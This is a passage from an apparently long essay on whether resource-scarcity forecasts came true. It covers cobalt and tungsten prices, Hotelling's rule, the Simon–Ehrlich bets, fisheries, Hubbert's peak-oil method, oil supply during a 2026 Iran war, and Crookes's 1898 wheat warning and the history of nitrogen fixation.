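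The price rose so much because users couldn't adjust quickly. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which people cut their use when the price rises by 1 per cent. Suppose supply falls by 10 per cent and demand has an elasticity of 0.1, as it might when factories have had no time to change their designs. The price must then rise to about 2.9 times its old level, or (1/0.9)^10, before users cut their purchases by a tenth. If the elasticity rises to 1 once they have had time to adjust, the same shortage raises the price by only 11 per cent.

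Companies recycled more cobalt and used less of it, and loudspeaker makers replaced cobalt-based magnets with ferrite, a cheap ceramic made largely from iron oxide. Cobalt producers also added capacity. Reason's *Money* (1981), an investment column, reported that output had already risen and consumption had fallen as users found substitutes. The recession of the early 1980s cut demand further, and in 1983 cobalt averaged $5.76 a pound, 38 per cent less than in 1977 after adjusting for inflation.

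Substitutes that required research took longer. The most powerful magnets of the 1970s combined cobalt with samarium, so cobalt's high price gave companies a strong reason to develop an alternative. In 1983 General Motors and Japan's Sumitomo announced stronger magnets made from neodymium, iron and boron. Cobalt was cheap again by then, but the new magnets are now common in electric cars and wind turbines.

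The relief from high prices was temporary. Cobalt again cost more than $10 a pound in 1984, and demand for rechargeable batteries helped push it to $39 in 2008. The response to high prices can also be slower. When China, North Korea and Russia cut their tungsten exports in 1963, the American price rose more than fourfold in three years. Shedd reports that mines outside the communist countries produced more and factories recycled more scrap, but demand was strong and the price did not return to its earlier level.

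Some substitutes have little to do with scarcity. Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, listed several that were spreading when the bet ended, including optical fibre in place of copper wire and hard ceramics in place of tungsten steel. Engineers developed optical fibre mainly because a hair-thin strand of glass can carry far more calls than a copper pair, so it would probably have replaced copper in long-distance lines even if copper had been cheap. Such inventions save scarce materials, but higher prices don't reliably produce them.

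### Hotelling's rule

The sequence so far begins when a shortage arrives. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling explained why prices might start rising much earlier. The owner of a mine can sell a tonne of ore now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the profit per tonne is going to grow faster than money in the bank, the owner should wait, and if it is going to grow more slowly, the owner should dig now. Owners will be content to do some of each only if the profit grows at the rate of interest. Hotelling's rule therefore says that

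p(t) − c(t) = (p(0) − c(0)) × (1 + r)^t

where p is the price, c is the cost of extracting one more tonne, r is the interest rate and t is the number of years from now. Economists call the difference between p and c the scarcity rent. It gives users a reason to save the material while plenty remains, which is the early signal missing from World3.

The rule also shows why a ten-year bet on prices is a poor test of scarcity. Suppose a metal sells for $100 a tonne and costs $80 to extract, so the scarcity rent is $20. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and better machinery cuts extraction costs by 2 per cent a year.

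| Year | Extraction cost ($) | Scarcity rent ($) | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 65 | 33 | 98 |
| 20 | 53 | 53 | 106 |
| 50 | 29 | 229 | 258 |

The metal is slightly cheaper after ten years, so Simon would win a bet on it. But the scarcity rent has been growing all along, and after fifty years the price has more than doubled.

Mineral prices have not followed this path. If scarcity rents had grown at the rate of interest since 1840, they would dominate prices by now, and prices would have risen steeply. The usual explanation is that discoveries and better technology keep enlarging the stock beyond what owners expected, which lowers the rent again. The path also depends on owners being confident that they will keep their mines. Chile, Zambia and other countries nationalised copper mines in the 1960s and 1970s, and a company that expects to lose its mine has a strong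 reason to extract the ore quickly.

### Evidence on costs and induced innovation

Extraction costs measure scarcity more directly than prices do. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse calculated how much labour and capital Americans used to produce a unit of each kind of raw material between 1870 and 1957. For minerals, the amount fell by more than three quarters, even though miners had used up many of the richest deposits. It also fell for farm products, and rose only for timber.

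These figures are evidence against the idea that scarcity had been slowing growth up to then, but they can't show what happens later, because even in World3, mining stays cheap until about half the resource is gone. Barnett and Morse also left pollution damage out of their costs.

Simon's argument also depended on scarcity prompting invention. The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors focus on ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. It goes further than substitution, in which a firm chooses among existing methods.

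Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan tested the idea on farming in the United States and Japan between 1880 and 1960. America had plenty of land and few workers, so labour was expensive compared with land. Its inventors produced reapers and later tractors, which let one person farm a larger area. In Japan, where land was scarce and workers were plentiful, farmers and research stations developed rice varieties that made good use of fertiliser and yielded more per hectare. Farm output grew at similar rates in both countries. Hayami and Ruttan found that changes in the relative prices of land, labour, machinery and fertiliser accounted for much of the change in how farmers combined them.

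The American evidence has become less clear. In 1993 Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode pointed out that American land became more expensive relative to labour for several decades. This should have turned inventors away from labour-saving machines, but mechanisation continued. Relative prices seem to influence what people try to invent without fully determining it, and a high price doesn't guarantee that they succeed.

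### The bet that Simon declined

After losing, Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Meadows quotes this in a newspaper column, where Ehrlich adds that he still expected metals to become more expensive eventually, but worried more about the planet's ability to absorb the damage people do.

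In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a bet on this second concern. They listed 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. These included higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, less tropical forest, smaller ocean catches per person, more deaths from AIDS and less firewood per person in poor countries. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. He said the offer was like predicting faster runners at the Olympics and being asked to bet on the condition of the track.

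Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. According to passages quoted in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on 11 of the trends by 2004 and Simon on one, with three too uncertain to call. With the latest data, they would have won on nine and Simon on three. Simon would have won on nearly all of his own measures. World life expectancy, for example, was 66.1 years in 1994, and people had gained 2.6 years by 2004 and another 3.9 by 2018. Desrochers and colleagues concluded that events had largely supported Simon's optimism again.

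Some of Ehrlich and Schneider's measures were poor, because people burn less firewood as they get richer and cropland per person falls when yields rise. But rising life expectancy doesn't rule out the harm Ehrlich feared, because it can continue for decades while carbon dioxide accumulates. Each side preferred indicators on which its own theory predicted success, so neither list could have settled the argument.

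Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), by a friend of Ehrlich's, reports that he later admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to understand how markets could lower the prices of metals. It also claims that he was "ultimately right" because much of what people need from nature has no market price. He was right about that, but it doesn't justify his bet, which was on metals that do have market prices.

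### What the mechanism needs

Scarcity corrects itself only if someone owns the resource and can profit from saving it, users pay a price that reflects its scarcity, they have enough time to adjust, and a substitute exists or can be invented. A forecaster of any disaster, including one caused by AI, has to check whether these conditions hold.

Time matters most for food, because a family that can't afford grain this month can't wait for a better variety of wheat the way a factory can wait for a new magnet. High cobalt prices in the mid-1990s led companies to start projects that would take three to six years to produce any metal. India's drought of 1965–67 left less time than that, so people depended on imported wheat.

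The last condition, that a substitute exists, depends on the material and even on how it is used. Chemists learned to make nitrogen fertiliser from air, and drillers eventually turned to shale when oil was expensive. But crops also need phosphorus, and nothing can replace it in that role. Higher prices can still reduce waste and make poorer phosphate rock worth mining, which may be enough for a very long time.

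No one owns the fish in the ocean, so a fisher who leaves a cod to breed will probably lose it to another boat. A higher price therefore encourages everyone to catch more. Suppose it costs $100 a day to run a boat. When fish sell for $1 a kilogram, the crew stops going out once the daily catch drops below 100 kilograms. If scarcity raises the price to $4, the crew keeps going out until the catch drops below 25 kilograms. If catches are proportional to the number of fish, only a quarter as many fish are left when fishing stops as at the $1 price. Rising prices therefore help to destroy the fish stock, whereas they would lead a mine owner to conserve ore.

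Something like this contributed to the collapse of the cod off Newfoundland, although mistaken scientific estimates and government policy also played a part. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and did not lift the ban until 2024. Desrochers and colleagues found that the world's supply of fish per person, including farmed fish, still rose by 7 per cent between 1994 and 2004. A market can thus provide a substitute without protecting the wild stock.

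Ownership helps, and some countries now give fishers tradable shares of a fixed total catch, but it isn't always enough. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a sole owner can profit from wiping out a species that breeds slowly. If a whale population grows by 3 per cent a year and money in the bank earns 6 per cent, the owner may make more by killing all the whales and investing the proceeds.

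Greenhouse gases have no owner and, in most places, no price. A power company pays for its coal but not for the damage its carbon dioxide does to other people, so its costs don't reflect the atmosphere's shrinking capacity to absorb emissions. Overcoming scarcity can make this problem worse, because people burn more coal, oil and gas when these fuels become cheaper to extract.

Governments can supply the missing price by charging a tax or selling a limited number of permits. Carbon prices now cover more than a quarter of the world's emissions, though many are low. Sabin thinks Simon overlooked how often cleaner air and water had depended on regulation that environmentalists demanded. Once a price or a rule exists, the mechanism Simon described can start to work as companies look for cheaper ways to comply. But a price on new emissions doesn't remove the carbon dioxide already in the air,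 much of which will stay there for centuries.

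## Forecasts of peak oil

Oil has owners and a market price, so a shortage should attract new supplies and substitutes, as the cobalt shortage of the 1970s did. Many petroleum geologists doubted that this would be enough, because higher prices do not increase the amount of oil in the ground. They expected world production to reach a maximum, known as peak oil, and then begin a lasting decline. From the late 1990s, several of them forecast when the peak would occur.

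### Hubbert's method

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, set out the reasoning in a talk to the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956. American crude oil output had grown by 7.9 per cent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. Growth had slowed since then, but half of all the oil Americans had ever produced came from the previous 16 years. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) relied on two facts to estimate when growth would stop. Output is zero before the first well and after the last, and the area under a graph of yearly output equals all the oil ever produced.

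He then drew the rest of the graph by hand. Each rectangle on his American graph's grid represented 25 billion barrels. He estimated that the country would eventually produce 150 billion, so the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles, and past production already filled two. Output was still rising, and old fields decline slowly, so the remaining four allowed only a few more years of growth. The curve peaked at about 1965. Adding another 50 billion barrels, equal to eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field, delayed the peak only to about 1970.

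Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels and placed the peak around the year 2000. Both forecasts covered only crude oil, excluding tar sands, oil shale and the liquids that companies extract from natural gas.

The equation that people now associate with him came later. According to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, Hubbert adopted it formally in 1982. If Q is the oil produced so far and U is the total that will ever be recovered, yearly output P is

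P = aQ(1 − Q/U)

where a is the rate at which Q grows at the start, when the bracket is close to 1. As Q approaches U, the bracket shrinks to zero and production stops. Q therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time, and P rises and falls like a bell. Output peaks when producers have extracted half of U.

Dividing both sides by Q gives

P/Q = a − (a/U) × Q

which is a straight line if we plot P/Q against Q. We can extend the line to the point where P/Q reaches zero, and the value of Q there is U.

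In the United States, for example, cumulative production (Q) was about 96 billion barrels by the end of 1970, and that year's output (P) was 3.5 billion, so P/Q was 3.65 per cent. By the end of 2008 Q was about 198 billion and P was 1.83 billion, so P/Q was 0.92 per cent. The ratio fell 2.73 percentage points while Q rose by 102 billion barrels, or 0.0268 points per billion. At that pace it would lose the last 0.92 points after another 34 billion barrels, so U is about 232 billion.

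By 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels and was still adding about 4 billion a year. The estimate also depends on which years we choose. A line through Hubbert's own figures for 1955 and the figures for 1970 puts U, the total that will ever be produced, at about 260 billion barrels, which the country has now almost reached.

### The United States and the world since 1956

The next table gives output in millions of barrels a day. World crude includes condensate, a light oil from gas wells. "All liquids" adds biofuels, other liquids from natural gas, and the volume that oil gains in refining. The American figures for 1970, 2008 and 2019 come from Deming, and the all-liquids figure for 2025 is derived from International Energy Agency (IEA) reports. The rest are rounded official statistics.

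| Year | US crude | World crude | World, all liquids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 7.2 | 17 | 18 |
| 1970 | 9.6 | 46 | 48 |
| 2000 | 5.8 | 68 | 77 |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 74 | 85 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 74 | 86 |
| 2019 | 12.3 | 82 | 100 |
| 2025 | 13.6 | 84 | 106 |

American oil output peaked in 1970 and fell for most of the next 38 years. Hubbert had forecast the peak five years too early from his preferred estimate of total recoverable oil, but got the year right from his higher estimate. He was also fairly close on its height, forecasting about 3 billion barrels a year against an actual 3.5 billion. Few other forecasts of scarcity did so well for so long, and the conference abstract *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* calls his "prescient and unwelcome".

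Then output began to rise, and in 2018 it passed the 1970 record. Deming calculates that production in 2019 was more than six times what Hubbert's higher curve projected.

The world forecast failed sooner. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* puts Hubbert's predicted world peak at about 12 billion barrels a year. The world produced about 25 billion barrels of crude in 2000, and output kept growing. In a 1976 television interview, Hubbert said that OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, might delay the peak by about ten years, but output didn't peak around 2010 either. By the mid-2010s the world had produced 1,250 billion barrels, the total he thought it would ever recover.

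Deming thinks the method was unsound from the start, because Hubbert admitted that production could have several peaks. The 1956 paper gives Illinois as an example. Output there peaked soon after 1905 and declined for 25 years, until prospectors began using seismographs to find oil under the glacial soil that covers most of the state. A second, much higher peak followed in 1940. A bell curve fitted to the first peak would have left out most of the state's oil.

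This is a good objection to applying the curve mechanically, but it is less damaging to the American forecast, because Hubbert used geologists' surveys as well as past output to estimate how much oil remained. He expected a third cycle in Illinois on those grounds. He wrongly assumed that new methods could slow the country's decline but not reverse it. Deming also blames Hubbert's enthusiasm in the 1930s for technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to replace markets. That may explain why Hubbert underrated the effect of prices, but the forecast has to be judged on its evidence.

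### The later dates

In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, who had both spent their careers in the oil industry, published *The End of Cheap Oil* in *Scientific American*. They counted only conventional oil, which excludes tar sands, very heavy oil and oil from shale. They estimated that the world had used about 800 billion barrels and had about 1,000 billion left, so half would be gone within about four years. They expected production to start declining before 2010.

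Their case depended on distrusting official reserve figures. In the late 1980s, several OPEC members raised their stated reserves by a combined total of about 300 billion barrels without announcing matching discoveries. They had a reason to exaggerate, because they were negotiating export quotas that depended partly on reserves.

Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, made the most precise forecast. In *Beyond Oil* (2005), he plotted the ratio of annual to cumulative world crude oil production against cumulative production, and estimated that the world would produce about 2,000 billion barrels in total. He expected production to peak when half of that had been produced, in late 2005. He gave Thanksgiving Day as the date of the peak, partly as a joke, and later moved it to 16 December.

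The Hirsch report, which Robert Hirsch and two colleagues wrote for the US Department of Energy in 2005, listed other people's dates for the peak, ranging from 2006 to after 2025, without giving its own. It estimated how long the world would need to prepare for a peak in conventional oil, and its remedies included more efficient vehicles and fuel from coal, gas and tar sands. The report concluded that a crash programme would have to start 20 years before the peak to avoid a serious shortage of liquid fuel. If governments waited until the peak, the shortage would last more than two decades. This forecast is conditional, and the rise in output since 2005 hasn't tested it.

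For several years Deffeyes seemed to be right. World crude output stayed between about 73 and 75 million barrels a day from 2005 to 2011, although the price reached $147 a barrel in July 2008. Total liquids output kept growing slowly because companies produced more natural gas liquids and biofuel. Whether oil seemed to have peaked therefore depended on whether people counted only crude or all liquids.

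The forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. World crude output grew by 10 million barrels a day between 2005 and 2025, but the United States supplied more than 8 million of that, and output in the rest of the world hardly grew. The IEA, which advises industrialised countries, stated in its 2010 outlook that conventional crude had peaked in 2006, and it later moved the date to 2008.

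So Campbell and Laherrère may have been nearly right about when the oil they counted would peak. But they expected a decline, and what followed was closer to a plateau. Geology was only one reason for the plateau. Saudi Arabia and its partners spent much of the period holding back oil they could have sold, partly because American shale had taken their customers.

### Why the recoverable total grew

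Hubbert had argued about U with another geologist, A. I. Levorsen, at a United Nations conference in 1949. Levorsen said that undiscovered oil exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind, and that estimates would rise as ideas improved. According to Deming, Hubbert called this "essentially metaphysical", because the amount of oil in the rocks doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

Hubbert was right that the amount of oil in the ground is fixed. But U is the part that people can extract at a profit, which depends on knowledge and price. His own paper shows how quickly estimates could change. Around 1950 a leading survey put the Middle East's oil at 155 billion barrels, and by 1956 he had to raise this to 375 billion. He also noted that producers recovered only about a third of the oil in a field. If that share rises to 40 per cent, the recoverable total grows by a fifth without any new discoveries.

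The largest change came from shale. Some oil lies in rock so dense that it can't flow to an ordinary well. Drillers can now bore down to a layer of this rock, turn the drill sideways and follow the layer for two miles or more. They pump in water and sand at high pressure to crack the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so that oil can flow out. Companies first combined horizontal drilling and fracturing on a large scale to extract gas. High oil prices in the 2000s gave them a strong reason to try the combination on oil-bearing rock in North Dakota and Texas.

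In 1995 the US Geological Survey estimated that companies could recover about 150 million barrels of oil from undrilled parts of the Bakken formation, which lies under North Dakota and Montana. In 2008 it raised the estimate to about 3.65 billion barrels, although the amount of oil in the formation had not changed.

Shale, or "tight", oil made up about 9 million of the 13 million barrels a day that the United States produced in 2024. Output from all other American wells was therefore less than half its 1970 level, so a defender of Hubbert can say that the oil he had in mind did decline, though more slowly than he expected. The oil shale he mentioned in 1956 was a different material, a rock that has to be heated before it yields oil. But tight oil is ordinary liquid crude that refineries can use in the same way, so excluding it makes no sense if the forecast is meant to predict whether a country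 will run short of oil.

Shale wells also decline quickly. Many lose more than half their output in the first year, so companies have to keep drilling to maintain production. People who still expect a peak in supply argue that shale has only delayed it. Resilience's *Peak Oil for Gen Z* (2026) renews the peak oil case for younger readers and urges them to prepare for a lower-energy future. Because wells decline so steeply, American output could fall within years if drilling stopped or the best sites ran out, though another new technique may have arrived by then.

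### From a peak in supply to a peak in demand

The recent debate is mostly about a different peak, in which production falls because people want less oil. A supply shortage makes oil expensive, whereas a lasting fall in demand keeps it cheap and leaves some of it permanently in the ground. Deming reports that Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, followed a neat Hubbert curve because customers switched to other fuels, and plenty of the coal remains.

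In all three scenarios in the IEA's 2024 outlook, oil demand peaked before 2030. In 2025 the agency brought back a scenario last used in 2019, in which governments adopt no new policies. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that demand in that scenario grows from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. OPEC expects 123 million by mid-century. In the IEA's scenario where governments also carry out firmly planned policies, demand peaks at 102 million around 2030, Gas Outlook reports. The IEA's outlook figures exclude biofuels, so they are lower than its monthly figures.

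Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the IEA's work on a fossil-fuel peak "total nonsense" and threatened to withdraw American support, which provides 14 per cent of the agency's budget. The agency denied that this pressure had led it to restore the old scenario, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025). NCEA (2026), an American energy think tank, welcomed the change because the earlier outlooks had assumed that countries would meet their goals for replacing fossil fuels. That is a fair complaint about the choice of scenarios, but the IEA attaches no probabilities to them, so neither the peak at 102 million nor the rise to 113 million is a forecast that events can refute.

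Geologists who warned about depletion were right that existing fields decline, so the world would need new wells even if demand stopped growing. The 2025 outlook estimated that keeping the market in balance would take projects producing another 25 million barrels a day within a decade, S&P Global reports.

### The Iran war

At the end of February 2026, war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and attacks on shipping closed the Strait of Hormuz to most tankers. Axios' *Iran war projected to bring first oil demand drop since COVID* (2026) reports that shipments through the strait fell from more than 20 million barrels a day to 3.8 million in early April. A ceasefire in June let some tankers through but soon broke down. The IEA's August *Oil Market Report* (2026) says that oil reached $105 a barrel on 23 July, after prices swung by almost $40 within the month.

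The shortage was severe, but the oil had not run out. In July, Gulf producers were pumping 8.3 million barrels a day less than before the war because they couldn't export that oil. Four months before the war, the IEA had expected 2026 supply to exceed demand by as much as 4.09 million barrels a day, according to Oman Observer's *World oil market faces even larger 2026 surplus, IEA says* (2025).

The speed of the changes also rules out depletion. World supply had fallen to less than 95 million barrels a day by May, more than 11 million below the 2025 average. Ageing fields worldwide cannot lose output that fast, and they cannot regain it. Yet Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October. In July, oil for immediate delivery cost more than oil for delivery months later, which suggests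 that traders expected the shortage to ease.

By November supply exceeded demand again, although attacks on tankers continued and Brent, the main international price, was still $95.71 a barrel, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). Diesel remained scarce. The IEA expects supply to average 108.1 million barrels a day in 2027, above the 2025 record, according to the Chinese news report *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (崔, 2026). In August the IEA had expected 110.3 million, so its forecast may well change again.

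The war could still bring forward a peak in demand, because importing countries now have another reason to use less oil. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief's *IEA* that many governments are turning to electricity to protect themselves from such shocks, but that the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook changed little. The outlook adds a case in which countries respond more strongly, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports that this could cut oil demand by more than 4 per cent by 2035. Beer (2026) finds in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that fossil fuel use falls only incrementally in four of the outlook's five possible futures.

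### Separate verdicts

Hubbert's forecast for American oil production held for almost half a century, so it shouldn't be listed as a simple failure. Production peaked when he predicted, and a long decline followed. The forecast failed only in implying that the country would never again produce as much.

Hubbert's forecast that world crude oil production would peak in about 2000 and Deffeyes's forecast of a peak in 2005 have both *failed*. Campbell and Laherrère's forecast for conventional oil also counts as *failed* if we require the decline they described, though they deserve credit for the plateau. Shale does not excuse any of the missed dates, because the forecasters' estimates of U were meant to cover what people would be able to produce.

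Forecasts of economic collapse did worse. Hubbert's 1956 paper doesn't contain one. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* blames the media for the idea that he said oil was running out. He wrote that other fossil fuels could replace it and that nuclear power could supply industry for far longer. Later writers did forecast collapse. In 2000 the engineer Richard Duncan predicted that permanent blackouts would begin around 2012 and that industrial civilisation would end by 2030. In 2006 Deffeyes wrote that the world would be back in the Stone Age by 2025. The world economy instead grew by more than half between 2005 and 2025.

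Expensive oil did do damage. The economist James Hamilton calculated in 2009 that the price rise of 2007–08 could explain much of the first year of the American recession. Industrial society did not collapse under the harsher test of the war, when world demand in the second quarter of 2026 was 5 million barrels a day (about 5 per cent) lower than a year earlier. But countries got through partly by drawing down stocks, which could not cover a decline that lasted for decades. The dated forecasts of collapse still count as *failed*, except for Duncan's, whose deadline of 2030 has yet to pass.

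The claim that oil production must peak some day is almost certainly true, because the Earth makes new oil far too slowly to matter. Its verdict is *unresolved* because it gives no date. It also gives no cause, so if output peaked around 2030 because drivers had bought electric cars, the claim would come true without the scarcity people worried about.

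## Whether the warnings prevented what they predicted

Ehrlich said he issued his warnings to prevent what they described. A warning counts as having prevented a disaster only if the response began after the warning, people acted because of it, and they did enough to change the outcome.

A response has to pass all three tests, of timing, cause and size, so the probabilities multiply. If we are 90 per cent sure of the timing and 50 per cent sure of each of the other two, the chance that the warning averted the disaster is about 22 per cent.

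### Crookes and the wheat supply

William Crookes, a British chemist, has the best claim to have helped prevent a shortage he forecast. In his September 1898 *Address of the President before the British Association*, he warned that England and all civilised nations "stand in deadly peril of not having enough to eat".

In 1898, William Crookes counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", mostly people of European descent who lived on wheat, up from 371 million in 1871. They needed 2,324 million bushels a year for food and seed, but the latest harvest had produced only 1,921 million, and stocks from earlier years had covered most of the gap. Crookes went through the wheat-growing countries one by one and found room for only about 100 million more acres of wheat. At the average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre, that land could feed the growing number of bread-eaters until 1931.

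After that, farmers would need higher yields, and so more nitrogen. At the Rothamsted research station, plots without fertiliser had yielded 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years. Plots that received 560 pounds of nitrate per acre each year, along with other minerals, had yielded 36.4. Each extra bushel therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate. Crookes wanted to raise the world average by 7.3 bushels, to 20, on the existing 163 million acres, which would take

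7.3 × 22.86 × 163 million = 27 billion pounds

or 12 million tons a year. Nearly all natural nitrate came from a desert in Chile, which exported 1.2 million tons a year. Crookes thought the deposits might last fifty years at about that rate, but only four if farmers used as much as he proposed.

The air contains an almost unlimited supply of nitrogen, but most plants can't use it until it has combined with other elements in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate, a step chemists call fixing. Crookes had shown in 1892 that a strong electric current can make nitrogen burn in air, producing nitric acid. He calculated that cheap hydroelectric power could make nitrate for £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate, and said that Niagara Falls could supply all the electricity without losing much of its flow.

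He was wrong to think Niagara could supply enough power. By his own figures, each ton needed 14,000 kilowatt-hours, so 12 million tons a year would take about 19 gigawatts of continuous power. The whole river, from Lake Erie to Lake Ontario, could generate less than 6 gigawatts. Chemists needed a method that used much less electricity.

Crookes forecast famine only if nobody found a new source of nitrogen, and he expected chemists to find one. He said that the chemist would "step in and postpone the day of famine". The Spectator compared his forecast to Jevons's "sensational predictions" about coal.

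In 1931 there was too much wheat. American farmers received about 39 cents a bushel, down from more than a dollar two years earlier, partly because of the Depression and partly because of large stocks. Crookes had doubted that Canada could expand its wheat area much, yet it grew from about 4 million acres around 1900 to about 25 million in 1930. Farmers there were planting Marquis wheat, which ripened early enough for the short northern summer. Its breeders made the original cross in 1892, before Crookes's speech, so the speech did not prompt the cross.

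Synthetic fertiliser also had little to do with the glut. Around 1930 the world made roughly 1 million tonnes of synthetic ammonia nitrogen a year, about a hundredth of what farmers use now, and the prairies received almost none of it. So the shortage Crookes predicted for the 1930s would not have happened even if chemists had failed to synthesise ammonia.

### How chemists fixed nitrogen

Some of the work began before the speech. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) describes how the German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro patented in 1895 a way to absorb nitrogen in hot metal carbides. They wanted to make cyanide for extracting gold, and their colleagues did not propose the related compound calcium cyanamide as a fertiliser until 1901. Factories were making 120,000 tons of it a year by 1914.

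In 1903 the physicist Kristian Birkeland and the engineer Samuel Eyde developed an electric arc method in Norway, similar in principle to the one Crookes had proposed. Their company, Norsk Hydro, was selling fertiliser by 1907. The process used so much electricity that it was practical only near large waterfalls.

Fritz Haber, a German chemist, found a cheaper method. In 1904 two brothers who ran a chemical firm in Vienna asked him to investigate how nitrogen combines with oxygen or hydrogen. Nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, but Haber's yield at ordinary pressure was only 0.005 per cent. High temperatures speed up the reaction but also break down the ammonia. After another chemist, Walther Nernst, disputed his results, Haber repeated the experiments under pressure. He and his English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, raised the pressure to about 200 atmospheres, removed the ammonia as it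 formed, and fed the unused gases back in.

They demonstrated the apparatus to the chemical company BASF in July 1909. It was less than a metre high, and Carl Bosch, a BASF engineer and chemist, had to scale it up to a factory. His colleagues ran more than two thousand tests to find a cheap iron catalyst, and he designed a double-walled steel vessel because hydrogen had made the original tubes brittle, causing them to burst. The first plant opened in September 1913 and produced 20 tons of ammonia a day.

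The main successes came after Crookes's 1898 speech, so the timing is consistent with the warning having prompted them. The evidence that it did is mixed. Friedrich (2019), in *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty*, describes the speech as one of the most publicised of its time and says it was widely seen as a challenge. *1900 On the brink of famine*, the Norwegian company Hydro's own history, also credits Crookes with adding to concern about food. In November 1905 the chemist Otto Witt, who had been a consultant to Birkeland and Eyde, repeated the warning in a Berlin lecture attended by BASF's managing director, and suggested that Chilean nitrate would begin to run out by the mid-1920s.

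But BASF had already committed to fixing nitrogen by then. The company wanted to expand beyond dyes, and anyone who broke Chile's near-monopoly on nitrate could expect large profits. Governments also needed nitrate for explosives. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had tried to make ammonia himself, wrote in 1903 that a country cut off from Chile could hardly fight a war. When the British navy did cut Germany off in 1914, the German state paid for enormous new plants. Travis thinks that synthetic ammonia might otherwise have remained one of many new industrial processes.

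According to *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008), Haber said in his 1920 Nobel lecture that his main reason for synthesising ammonia was to meet growing demand for food and replace the nitrogen that harvests remove from fields. By then he was notorious for organising Germany's poison gas attacks, so he had good reason to emphasise food over munitions. His account is also weak evidence that Crookes's warning influenced him, because many chemists knew that demand for nitrogen was rising.

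### How many people depend on synthetic nitrogen

Erisman estimates that synthetic nitrogen fed 44 per cent of the world's population in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds that most published estimates are between 40 and 50 per cent. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* puts the number of people fed this way at 3.8 billion. The 12 million tons of nitrate that Crookes asked for contain about 2 million tonnes of nitrogen, and farmers now use around fifty times as much.

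These percentages depend on what farmers would have done without the fertiliser. Erisman assumes that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. Farmers could have grown more beans and clover, whose roots host bacteria that fix nitrogen, but these crops take up land and many yield less food than cereals. Manure mostly recycles nitrogen that is already on the farm.

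The estimates also assume roughly today's diets. Friedrich reports that without synthetic nitrogen the world could feed about 6 billion people if nobody wasted food or overate. So 3.8 billion is a poor estimate of how many people would have starved. A world without synthetic nitrogen would probably have had fewer people, less meat, more farmland and more hunger.

Even so, the response easily passes the size test for the second half of the century, but Crookes's warning may not have caused it. Farmers did not depend heavily on synthetic nitrogen until after about 1950, so chemists had half a century to work out how to make it. With profits and military contracts on offer, someone would probably have succeeded in that time without his warning.

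### Why foundations paid for crop research

The breeding programme behind the Green Revolution began 25 years before Ehrlich's book. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965* gives several reasons for the programme, few of which involve a forecast. John Ferrell, an official in the Rockefeller Foundation's health division, had lobbied unsuccessfully for a farming programme in Mexico throughout the 1930s. The Second World War then forced the foundation to abandon projects in Europe and Asia, which freed staff for other work. Mexico's new president wanted to modernise farming, and the US government wanted Mexico as an ally.

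Henry Wallace, the American vice-president and a former corn breeder, toured Mexican farms in 1940. He told the Rockefeller Foundation's president that higher yields of corn and beans would do more for the country than anything else. In 1941 the foundation sent three professors on a 5,000-mile survey by station wagon, and the programme started in 1943. The professors were responding to hunger they could see. Rockefeller charities had already been promoting scientific farming in the American South since 1906.

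Fear of population growth mattered more as the work spread to Asia. In *The Rockefeller Foundation and the green revolution, 1941–1956*, Perkins (1990) finds that the foundation's scientists saw rapid population growth as the main source of hunger and communist subversion. By the time the foundation started its Indian programme in 1956, two American bestsellers of 1948 had made the fear of overpopulation widely familiar: *Road to Survival* by the ecologist William Vogt and *Our Plundered Planet* by Fairfield Osborn, the president of the New York Zoological Society. Both argued that growing populations were wearing out the world's soil.

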